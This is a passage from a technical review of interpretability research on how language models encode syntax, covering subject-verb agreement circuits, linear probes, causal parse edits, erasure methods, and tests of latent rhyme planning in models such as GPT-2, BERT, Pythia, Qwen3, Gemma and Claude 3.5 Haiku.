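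However, this happened only when the outer subject was plural, the inner subject singular and the added noun plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The models may have matched the verb to "keys" or "cabinets", or simply favored plural verbs, since they made more errors with singular subjects in general. The result shows that GPT-2's command of agreement is fragile, but it doesn't identify the rule GPT-2 follows when it fails.

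Lampinen objected that the human participants had received instructions, whereas the models had received only the test sentences. According to Lappin, Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and put two or eight example sentences before each test. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex structures. The larger version did better than people on almost all of them. Both improved considerably with eight examples.

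Even the smaller Chinchilla is several times the size of the largest GPT-2, so the examples may not account for the whole difference between the two studies. But the improvement from two examples to eight occurred without any change to the models' weights. A low score on bare sentences can therefore understate what a model can do. Similarly, a researcher who tests only bare sentences might miss an agreement mechanism that becomes active with more context.

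For newer models, the evidence comes mainly from related tests. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they can still access long stretches of text that people would forget. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that attractors still lower models' overall accuracy, though not uniformly, and suggests that models may rely more on specific patterns than on a general rule.

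*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension with 360 sentences nested one to six levels deep and 9,720 questions about them. As depth increased, the six models' scores fell and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened, reaching a median of more than 25 percentage points. The models apparently relied more on what usually happens, such as dogs chasing cats, as the structure became harder to follow. Answering these questions takes more than getting agreement right, because a model could choose every verb form correctly without identifying who chased whom.

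### Where transformers encode number

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and two other transformers. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a run where the subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa. They then measured the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's. If the ratio rose from 0.010 to 0.012, the neuron's effect would be 0.2.

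In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed its subject, the effects of the most influential neurons grew towards the last layers. When even a single adverb separated the two, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. This difference resembles the division between short-range and long-range units in recurrent networks. Similar sentence structures also shared more of their influential neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends the idea of shared units to different types of agreement. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in GPT-2's attention heads.

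Two adverbs before the verb, as in "The father openly and deliberately avoids", didn't weaken GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form, but phrases containing another noun did. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that adverbs in the same position made tree probes much less accurate at identifying the link between subject and verb. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that tree probes can miss a subject-verb link that a model still uses.

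In the experiment, a plural outer subject greatly reduced GPT-2 Medium's preference for a singular inner verb, even when the inner subject and verb were adjacent. The plural "keys" may therefore partly explain why the models got "holds" wrong in the long nested clauses.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested whether BERT uses a linear code for number. They trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural subjects, removed the direction it found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had eight perpendicular directions. They then intervened by replacing a vector's coordinate λ along each direction with (1 − α)λ. Setting α to 1 erases the coordinate, and setting it to 2 reverses its sign. The strongest results came from α = 5, which reverses the sign and makes the coordinate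 four times as large.

BERT originally chose the right verb 91.7 per cent of the time in sentences with a relative clause. After researchers changed its layer 8 vectors along eight directions at all positions, it chose the wrong verb 84.6 per cent of the time. Erasing the subject's number would only have reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, so this is strong evidence that BERT uses a linear code for number. Results were similar in 25 versions of BERT trained from different starting weights. Changing the same eight directions at words other than nouns and verbs didn't impair BERT's predictions of those words, but changing eight random directions impaired them severely.

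The location of the code for the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" reveals the number of the main subject. Here, changing the vector at the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 reduced accuracy almost to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also reveals the number, and changing the vector at the subject alone had no effect. By the last layer, the code had moved to the position of the main verb, and reversing it there left accuracy at 7.6 per cent.

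The first of these sentences also shows that BERT takes the number from the correct noun. The researchers changed only the vector at "author", and the verb changed with it, even though "teachers" is closer to the verb. But changing the number at "author" doesn't explain why BERT uses that noun.

### Circuits for agreement

Circuits could explain how models make verbs agree with subjects across a nested clause. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built one for Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using features from sparse autoencoders and sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" rather than "do". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In a second pathway, features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases help move this information to the end of the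 clause.

This second pathway comes close to explaining how the model handles the structure. However, when the researchers replaced everything outside the 86-part circuit with average values, the circuit accounted for only 21 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Pythia-70M also handled relative clauses and prepositional phrases in much the same way. With one level of nesting, a flat signal that a modifier has started or ended might be enough, without representing the tree.

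In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) searched individual attention and feed-forward blocks for a small set of weights whose outputs separate singular from plural subjects, then removed those weights from the full model. In GPT-2 Small, they found such a set in the attention block of layer 6. Removing it substantially lowered agreement accuracy, including on sentences with two intervening nouns, although the search had used sentences with one. Removing random sets of the same size did not have this effect.

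Lepori and colleagues found no circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium, though they did find one for pronouns such as "themselves". They caution that their method can't show that a computation is absent. The method may have failed because it examines one block at a time, while Finlayson and colleagues found that agreement is spread over more layers in larger models.

The most detailed account so far concerns Pythia-1B, the model in which Ji and colleagues found a stack code for brackets. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the model's agreement signal to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. The attention head, in layer 13, carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, where three of the other eight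 neurons promote the correct verb form and five work against it.

The circuit's necessity is the share of the preference for the correct verb that disappears when average values replace the circuit's activations. Its sufficiency is how far the preference shifts when activations from a sentence with the opposite subject number replace the circuit's own, as a share of the shift from changing the subject itself. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, the preference was 3.48 on a logarithmic scale. Changing the subject moved it to −3.48, a shift of 6.96. Swapping only the circuit's activations moved it to −2.29, a shift of 5.77, so the sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent.

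| Words before the verb | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| The guard | 67 | 78 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

The head's signal is also linear. Its output has 256 dimensions, but a single direction carried essentially all of its effect on agreement, and swapping the other 255 dimensions changed almost nothing.

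The circuit is incomplete, and the researchers chose some of its neurons by hand. When they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42 per cent, but the model still strongly preferred the correct form, so it must rely partly on components outside the circuit in such sentences. The circuit also changed during training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of training steps, using two heads in layer 15, and the head in layer 13 took over much later. A researcher who kept monitoring the early heads would eventually have missed most of the signal, with no clear sign of the change in the model's behaviour.

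The relative clauses in these tests are easier than those in the nested experiments. Their inner verbs are in the past tense, and "liked" has the same form with "doctor" and "doctors", so the model never has to resolve two agreements at once. The inner noun is also always singular, so the tests leave out the hard case of a singular subject followed by a plural attractor.

### Which noun supplies the number

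A model can encode number linearly and still have to choose which noun the verb agrees with. Suppose that each noun's vector contains +1 for plural or −1 for singular along one direction, and that an attention head at the position before the verb adds these values, weighted by attention. In "The cat that the foxes chase", a weight of 0.7 on "cat" and 0.2 on "foxes" gives −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5, which favours "moves". Swapping the weights gives +0.5, which favours "move". A linear probe would read both nouns' numbers correctly in either case, but the choice of verb form depends on the attention weights, which are computed from scores that compare pairs of vectors.

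Several results support this division of labour. In the small transformers that Sharma and colleagues trained on template sentences, blocking attention from the verb to the subject usually reduced agreement accuracy to chance. In Pythia-1B, swapping only what the main attention head read from the subject's position had a sufficiency of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the preposition and 0.02 for the attractor. The preposition's score suggests that the model passes on the subject's number partly in stages.

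The two sentences in each pair differed only in the subject's number, so the low figure for the attractor in the swap just shows that little of that information reached the head through the attractor. Measuring how the head responds to the attractor's own number would require changing the attractor and keeping the subject fixed. Some interference does occur, since Pythia-1B's remaining errors involved attractors of the opposite number.

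Attention could itself use linear features to choose which noun a verb agrees with. Clause-boundary features like those in Pythia-70M might mark "cat" as the noun whose verb has not yet appeared, much as the depth code in Yao, Peng and colleagues' bracket design marks the correct opening bracket. Editing a model's representation of relative clauses can test this more directly than editing its representation of grammatical number.

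The distinction also suggests that recurrent networks and transformers fail on long nested clauses for different reasons. The LSTM has too few long-range units to store a second noun's number. In a transformer, the vectors for "keys", "man" and "cabinets" remain available at their own positions, so its difficulty is more likely to be choosing among them. A linear probe might correctly classify "man" as singular even in sentences where GPT-2 assigns "hold" a higher probability than "holds".

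## Whether a readable tree predicts or drives what the model writes

If language models write grammatical sentences by using the trees that probes find in them, models with more readable trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and found almost no relationship between how readable a model's trees were and how well it handled grammar.

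### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a grammatical sentence, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", and an ungrammatical one, such as the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The researchers trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and a probe that identifies the word governing each word, and so also recovers the direction of each edge. A model with generally richer vectors might do better at both probing and grammar, so they added a control probe unrelated to trees. For pairs of words with the same part of speech, it estimated the distance between the words in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context.

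They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score on the grammatical sentences. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains, corrected for chance. It can fall slightly below zero.

| Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
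| Governing word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| Control, at the governing-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.031 |

A model whose attachment score was ten points higher scored about 1.3 points better on BLiMP, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the control probe was a statistically significant predictor.

Of BLiMP's 13 types of grammatical phenomenon, syntax probes predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with their antecedents. Adjusted R² was 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal probe. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (0.30), so one correlation of this size is poor evidence that syntax is responsible. For subject-verb agreement, the slopes were slightly negative.

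Agarwal and colleagues also checked, in four difficult test sets, whether the structural probe found the edge that decides the answer, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four, the probe finding the edge and the model getting the pair right coincided only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models. They then compared whole trees within each model. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for pairs the model got right than for pairs it got wrong.

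### What a weak correlation can hide

These results are a good reason not to rank models' grammatical ability by their attachment scores, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular model does not use its readable tree.

One problem is that 32 models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If the models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.57, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

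A narrow range of scores can also hide a real dependence. Suppose that differences in tree quality produce a standard deviation of one point in models' grammar scores, and unrelated differences in size and training data produce a standard deviation of four points. Tree quality would then explain 1/(1 + 16), or about 6 per cent, of the variance. If tree quality varied four times as much, the same dependence would explain half. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that accuracies were too close together for the governing-word probe to have any predictive power.

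The comparisons within models avoid this problem, but the match rate is limited by how often the model and the probe are each right. If a model gets 90 per cent of the pairs right and the probe finds 50 per cent of the edges, the two must match between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, however closely they are related, so the observed range would be uninformative. Accuracies varied widely between models in these test sets, so this can't explain every case. The probe can also miss an edge that the model uses, as probably happens when adverbs separate a subject from its verb. Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on the models, so their study can't settle whether the models use the trees.

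### A direction for grammaticality

A model could also represent grammaticality without representing a tree. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a single direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average final-layer vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones. They then classified a new sentence as grammatical if its vector had a positive dot product with this difference.

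They fitted this direction to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. A test set counted as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. The smallest model succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the test sets and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 94.0 per cent. A model could succeed with only modest accuracy. In a later experiment, five of the strongest models averaged about 67 per cent accuracy on English, where guessing would give 50.

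Li and Kim ruled out several simpler explanations. When they fitted the direction to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the direction doesn't just track probability. Testing on implausible sentences lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average. Removing what the direction shared with directions for truth, plausibility and similar properties also made little difference.

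The direction can't explain how a model chooses the grammatical word. All 25 models process text from left to right, so the probability of "aggravate" depends on the vectors up to the word before it. Li and Kim found no signal there, as expected, because neither sentence contains an error yet. The signal appears at the critical word, after the model has assigned that word's probability, so it could influence only later words. Li and Kim didn't test whether it does, and they note that nobody has yet linked the signal to representations of syntactic structure.

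Their results suggest that probe scores and behaviour may also diverge because models encode grammatical distinctions that their probabilities only partly reflect. When the task was to choose between the two sentences of a pair, the direction did up to 13.4 points worse than the model's own probabilities in small models, but up to 6.9 points better in larger ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes trained on synthetic sentence pairs outperformed string probabilities.

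### Editing the parse

Some experiments change the representation and check whether the output changes with it. These come closest to showing that a model uses its tree. In the agreement experiments, reversing a subject's encoded number reversed the verb's number, but this didn't show how the model selected that noun for the verb to agree with. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, edited information that could guide this selection.

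Their test sentences had a gap where the verb should be, as in "The skater the officers love ___ happy". To predict "is" rather than "are", BERT has to treat the gap as outside the relative clause. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight perpendicular directions. They used only past-tense verbs in training to keep grammatical number out of these directions. They then edited the vector at the gap by replacing its coordinate λ along each direction with 4|λ| to mark the gap as inside the clause, or with −4|λ| to mark it as outside.

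BERT-base originally gave the wrong verb 8 per cent of the probability shared between "is" and "are". Marking the gap as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest rise in layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the share by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the share was already so low that there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking the gap as outside lowered the share by up to 16 points.

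The controls make this result convincing. Edits in ten random subspaces of the same size caused only very small changes, which didn't follow the predicted pattern. The real edits had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on those where both nouns had the same number, although general damage to the vector should have caused errors there too. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly. Probes could tell whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90 per cent accuracy in every layer after the initial word vectors, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Probe accuracy alone would have suggested that the model used this information in all those layers.

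BERT therefore uses a linear code for clause boundaries when it chooses which noun the verb agrees with. But this code only marks whether a word is inside or outside a clause, and Ravfogel and colleagues left out clauses nested within other clauses. The effect is also partial, since the wrong verb received only about a fifth of the probability even after the strongest edit.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited whole parses. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the verb is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. The researchers trained probes on BERT-large to predict tree distance or depth. Holding each probe fixed, they adjusted the sentence's vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the parse they wanted, then ran the remaining layers on the adjusted vectors.

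With a three-layer, non-linear distance probe, edits towards the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs in layers including 6 to 14. In layers 4 to 21, they raised it significantly more than edits towards the singular parse did. This comparison is a control, because damage unrelated to the parse should affect both kinds of edit alike. The paper plots the sizes of the shifts but states only where they were significant. Edits made with the linear distance probe had weaker effects, and those made with the depth probe had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the choice of parse made little difference with any of the probes.

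GPT-2 is a harder case because it predicts each word from only the words before it. After "Even though the band left the party", the party could be what the band left, or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) modelled this with a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack. At each step the parser either links the top two pieces, in either direction, or moves on to the next word. One probe predicted these steps from linear distances and depths, another applied a small neural network to the vectors of the top two pieces, and a third didn't use a stack.

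The researchers then pushed GPT-2's vectors towards one parse or the other. When they used the neural network probe, the matching continuation became up to about eight times as likely, with the largest change in layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2. The paper equates this with 3 nats, but an eightfold change is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be about twentyfold. Edits using the other two probes didn't have the predicted effect, so changing the linear geometry didn't steer the model, even though distances in the largest GPT-2 correlated with tree distances as well as BERT-base's did.

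The controls gave less clear results than in the relative clause experiment. Eisape and colleagues also measured one continuation that fits both parses and another, a full stop, that fits neither, so its probability should not have changed. They describe the effects on these two continuations as harder to interpret, and the effects overall as small in absolute terms.

In both studies of whole parses, the non-linear probes worked best, but this doesn't show that the models encode syntax non-linearly. An edit made with a flexible probe can move each sentence's vectors in a different direction, and may change features that only correlate with a parse, such as which kinds of word are likely next. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same eight directions for every sentence with a given type of clause, so their edit was less able to change such features.

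### Redundant copies

A failed edit is hard to interpret because the model may store the same information twice. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a vector that contains two identical copies of a parse. If the probe learns to read one copy and the model reads the other, an edit based on the probe won't change the output, even though the model uses the parse.

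BERT seems to store syntax redundantly. The researchers estimated that the first half of a word's vector carries 2.2 nats of information about the word's depth in the tree, the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so most of the information in one half is also in the other.

To make probes read every copy, they hid a random part of the vector at each training step. Edits based on these probes affected which words BERT chose even when the probe measured depth, which had shown little effect before. The edits also changed the answers of a question-answering BERT, where the 2021 study had found almost no sign that the model used syntax. Hiding inputs made the probes less accurate, so better parsing doesn't explain the larger effects. Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect, but they gave the same answer to every test prompt, so the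 test had little chance of detecting one.

Removing a probe's direction has the same weakness. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed these directions from small networks trained on tasks that included tracking bracket depth, then trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Removing one direction had barely reduced the available information, yet the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy on bracket depth.

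The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether a model needs the information. If the vector is (y, y), setting the first entry to zero ruins a model that reads the first entry but doesn't affect one that reads the second, even though y is still available to both. So when Sharma and colleagues removed the depth direction from their bracket models and saw no effect, that was only weak evidence that the models didn't use depth.

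Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, aiming to continue until no linear probe did better than chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. In this test, some representations that had earlier looked irrelevant accounted for most of the models' performance.

### General damage

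Repeated removal can cause the opposite error, because it deletes much else along with the target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared it with two methods that remove less in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection removes the directions between the average vectors of different classes. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. They used each method to remove information about grammatical relation labels from BERT's vectors, then measured how accurately BERT still predicted words. Its accuracy before any removal was 94.1 per cent.

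| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | After as many random removals (%) | After adding true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Class averages | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |

Repeated removal makes accuracy collapse, but the same number of random removals does even more harm, so the collapse is not evidence that BERT needs these labels. The other two methods cause smaller drops that random removals don't reproduce, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the labels.

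The last column tests whether the missing labels explain the loss. If they do, giving them back should restore accuracy, and it restores more of it for the two economical methods. The test is somewhat biased towards that explanation, because accuracy rose above the original 94.1 per cent, so the true labels must have supplied information BERT didn't have.

Ablating the same number of random directions isn't always a fair comparison, because they may carry much less variance than the probe's directions, as they did in the H-Probes ablations. The number of directions is also partly arbitrary. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that the number of removals an iterative method needs can change under a change of coordinates that preserves all the information.

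### What a convincing test needs

These failures suggest several requirements for a test of whether a model uses a tree:

- After a removal, the researcher should train a new probe to check that the information is gone. *MANCE* (2026), a study of erasure methods, uses a non-linear probe for this, since a linear one could miss what remains.
- The comparison should include random directions that match the removed ones in variance as well as number. Jiang used directions whose variance was within 20 per cent of the probe's.
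- Unrelated abilities should survive. *MANCE* measures the damage to a control concept and compares methods only at equal levels of damage.
- The intervention has to come before the computation that would read the tree, a condition that the bracket experiments didn't always meet.
- Where possible, the researcher should change the tree instead of deleting it, and predict in advance which outputs will change and which won't.

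The last requirement matters most, because damage can easily lower accuracy but is unlikely to produce the specific answer that a different tree implies. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment meets this requirement for a single clause boundary. For nested clauses, they suggest replacing the inside-or-outside label with the number of relative clauses that surround a word.

A suitable sentence would be "The cats that the fox that the dogs like chases ___ hungry", where the gap lies outside both relative clauses and the correct verb is "are". Changing the encoded depth at the gap from zero to one should make the verb agree with "fox" and become "is". Changing it to two should make the verb agree with "dogs" and return to "are". An edit that only favoured singular verbs more as the encoded depth increased couldn't produce that reversal.

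## Evidence that models plan ahead, and which methods detect it

Researchers can check a syntax probe against an annotated tree, but they can't annotate a plan in the same way because it concerns text the model hasn't written yet. Rhyming couplets help because the first line largely determines the sound the second must end on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such couplets to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

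Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the rhyming second line. They had expected the model to write a plausible line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

### Transcoders and the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

They found these features with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. If h is the input, the transcoder computes feature strengths z = f(W₁h + b₁), most of them zero, and predicts the output as W₂z + b₂. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the block and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer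 and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

The method replaces only the feed-forward blocks. It keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original run, so it can show what a head carries but not why the head attends where it does. If attention scores hold part of a nested structure, as the bracket experiments suggest, a transcoder would miss that part. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

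Since the transcoder only approximates the model, the researchers tested its predictions on the model itself. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the line end in "habit" and changed the words before it. The phrase "like a" disappeared because the "rabbit" features had been promoting comparisons. The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the couplet about the carrot, intervening this way had an effect only at the line break.

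The suppression is better evidence than the injection that Haiku relies on its own plan, because the injection shows only that the model will write towards a word the researchers inject. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model didn't plan.

### A causal definition of planning

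Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning, meaning planning that the model doesn't write out, by two effects of an internal representation:

- In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept later than the next token.
- In backward planning, it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one.

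Decoding a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that either condition is met. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model needs no plan to write them. Forward planning alone isn't enough either, because the future word may not affect the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas" and need that representation to give the right answer, but it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

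Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some representation of the noun to choose the article. Of the five Qwen3 models they tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. In a similar task, the smaller models could calculate how many dogs were left and still write "there are 1 dog", which showed that their errors didn't come from failing to work out the answer.

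The researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer to find features for the planned noun. Setting these to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help. To test whether the noun's features made "an" more likely directly, the researchers repeated the intervention with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that the noun's features act partly through others that select the article.

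This plan spans only two words. On couplets, the same models planned much less. In the larger models, features near the end of the second line indicated that the line was about to end, which caused attention to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach. By the two-part definition, the models planned forward but hardly backward, except for a few features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

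### Redirecting the rhyme at two positions

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. The rhyme could be decoded at the line break more clearly in larger models. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

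The patching test used pairs of prompts that differed in their rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". It copied vectors from the first prompt's run into the second's, either at the rhyme word or at the line break, and measured how often the new line rhymed with the first prompt's word. The table shows the results of replacing the vectors in every layer.

| Model | Redirected at the rhyme word (%) | Redirected at the line break (%) |
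|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B could be redirected at the line break. In the other 13 models, the redirection rate there never exceeded 7 per cent. Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that influence shifted from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. The rate at the line break peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95 per cent confidence interval: 48 to 78 per cent), but steering with a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern.

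Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched only the path through these heads, they redirected 57 per cent of the rhymes, which is nine-tenths of the peak rate. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

Judged by the probes alone, all three of the largest models would seem to plan at the line break. Ma and Rui offer a reason why a probe can succeed where patching fails. If a head at the line break attends to the rhyme word, the line break's vector will contain the rhyme, whether or not any later computation reads it from there.

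Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this result in *What's the Plan?*, where they conclude that planning occurs in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the average vector for lines with the second rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with the first, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. This worked in every model when they added it at the rhyme word, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

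Both studies are therefore consistent with information about the rhyme reaching later positions by two routes. In most models, later positions attend directly to the rhyme word, so changing the representation at the line break doesn't affect the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads first copy the information to the line break, and later positions get it mainly from there. Changing the representation of the rhyme word in an early layer affects the rhyme in either case, because both routes start there.

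For the same reason, steering at the rhyme word is weak evidence of planning. Changing that word's vector in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme would respond. Maar and colleagues found better evidence by testing the words in between. They deleted the last word of each couplet's second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for normal lines.

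The words before a rhyme prepare for it, but this preparation may begin only a few words earlier. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only near the end of the second line. Across four examples, patching these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect.

Hanna and Ameisen found little such preparation in Qwen3, a model family that Maar and colleagues also tested. The results may differ because the tests did. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and continued steering towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the second line. The model could therefore find the rhyme without help from the earlier words in the second line, which would hide a small amount of preparation. Removing the first line makes the result depend on the second line alone.

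### Transcoder features in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that six methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, never produced the intended rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, but intervening on transcoder features worked. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected one for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent when done at the last token of the prompt, and had almost no effect at any other position.

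The first version of the paper presented its result as a replication of the planning site in Haiku and concluded that transcoders were necessary to observe planning. A revision in July 2026 narrows both claims. The position with a causal effect is the last token of the prompt, and further experiments showed that the line break has no such effect in these models. The claim that transcoders are necessary now applies only relative to the six methods tested. The revision also presents a claim about the minimum number of layers for planning as a hypothesis, because it rests on a comparison of two models.

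Even the narrower claim needs qualifying. Four of the six failed methods also choose transcoder features to inject, so the failures don't separate transcoders from methods that use the residual stream directly. Jacopin also intervened at the last token rather than at the rhyme word, where Maar and colleagues' steering vectors worked in every model they tried. Most importantly, the prompt in the main example already contained the whole last line except its final word, so "around" was the next word. Raising its probability shows control over the next token, which Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning excludes.

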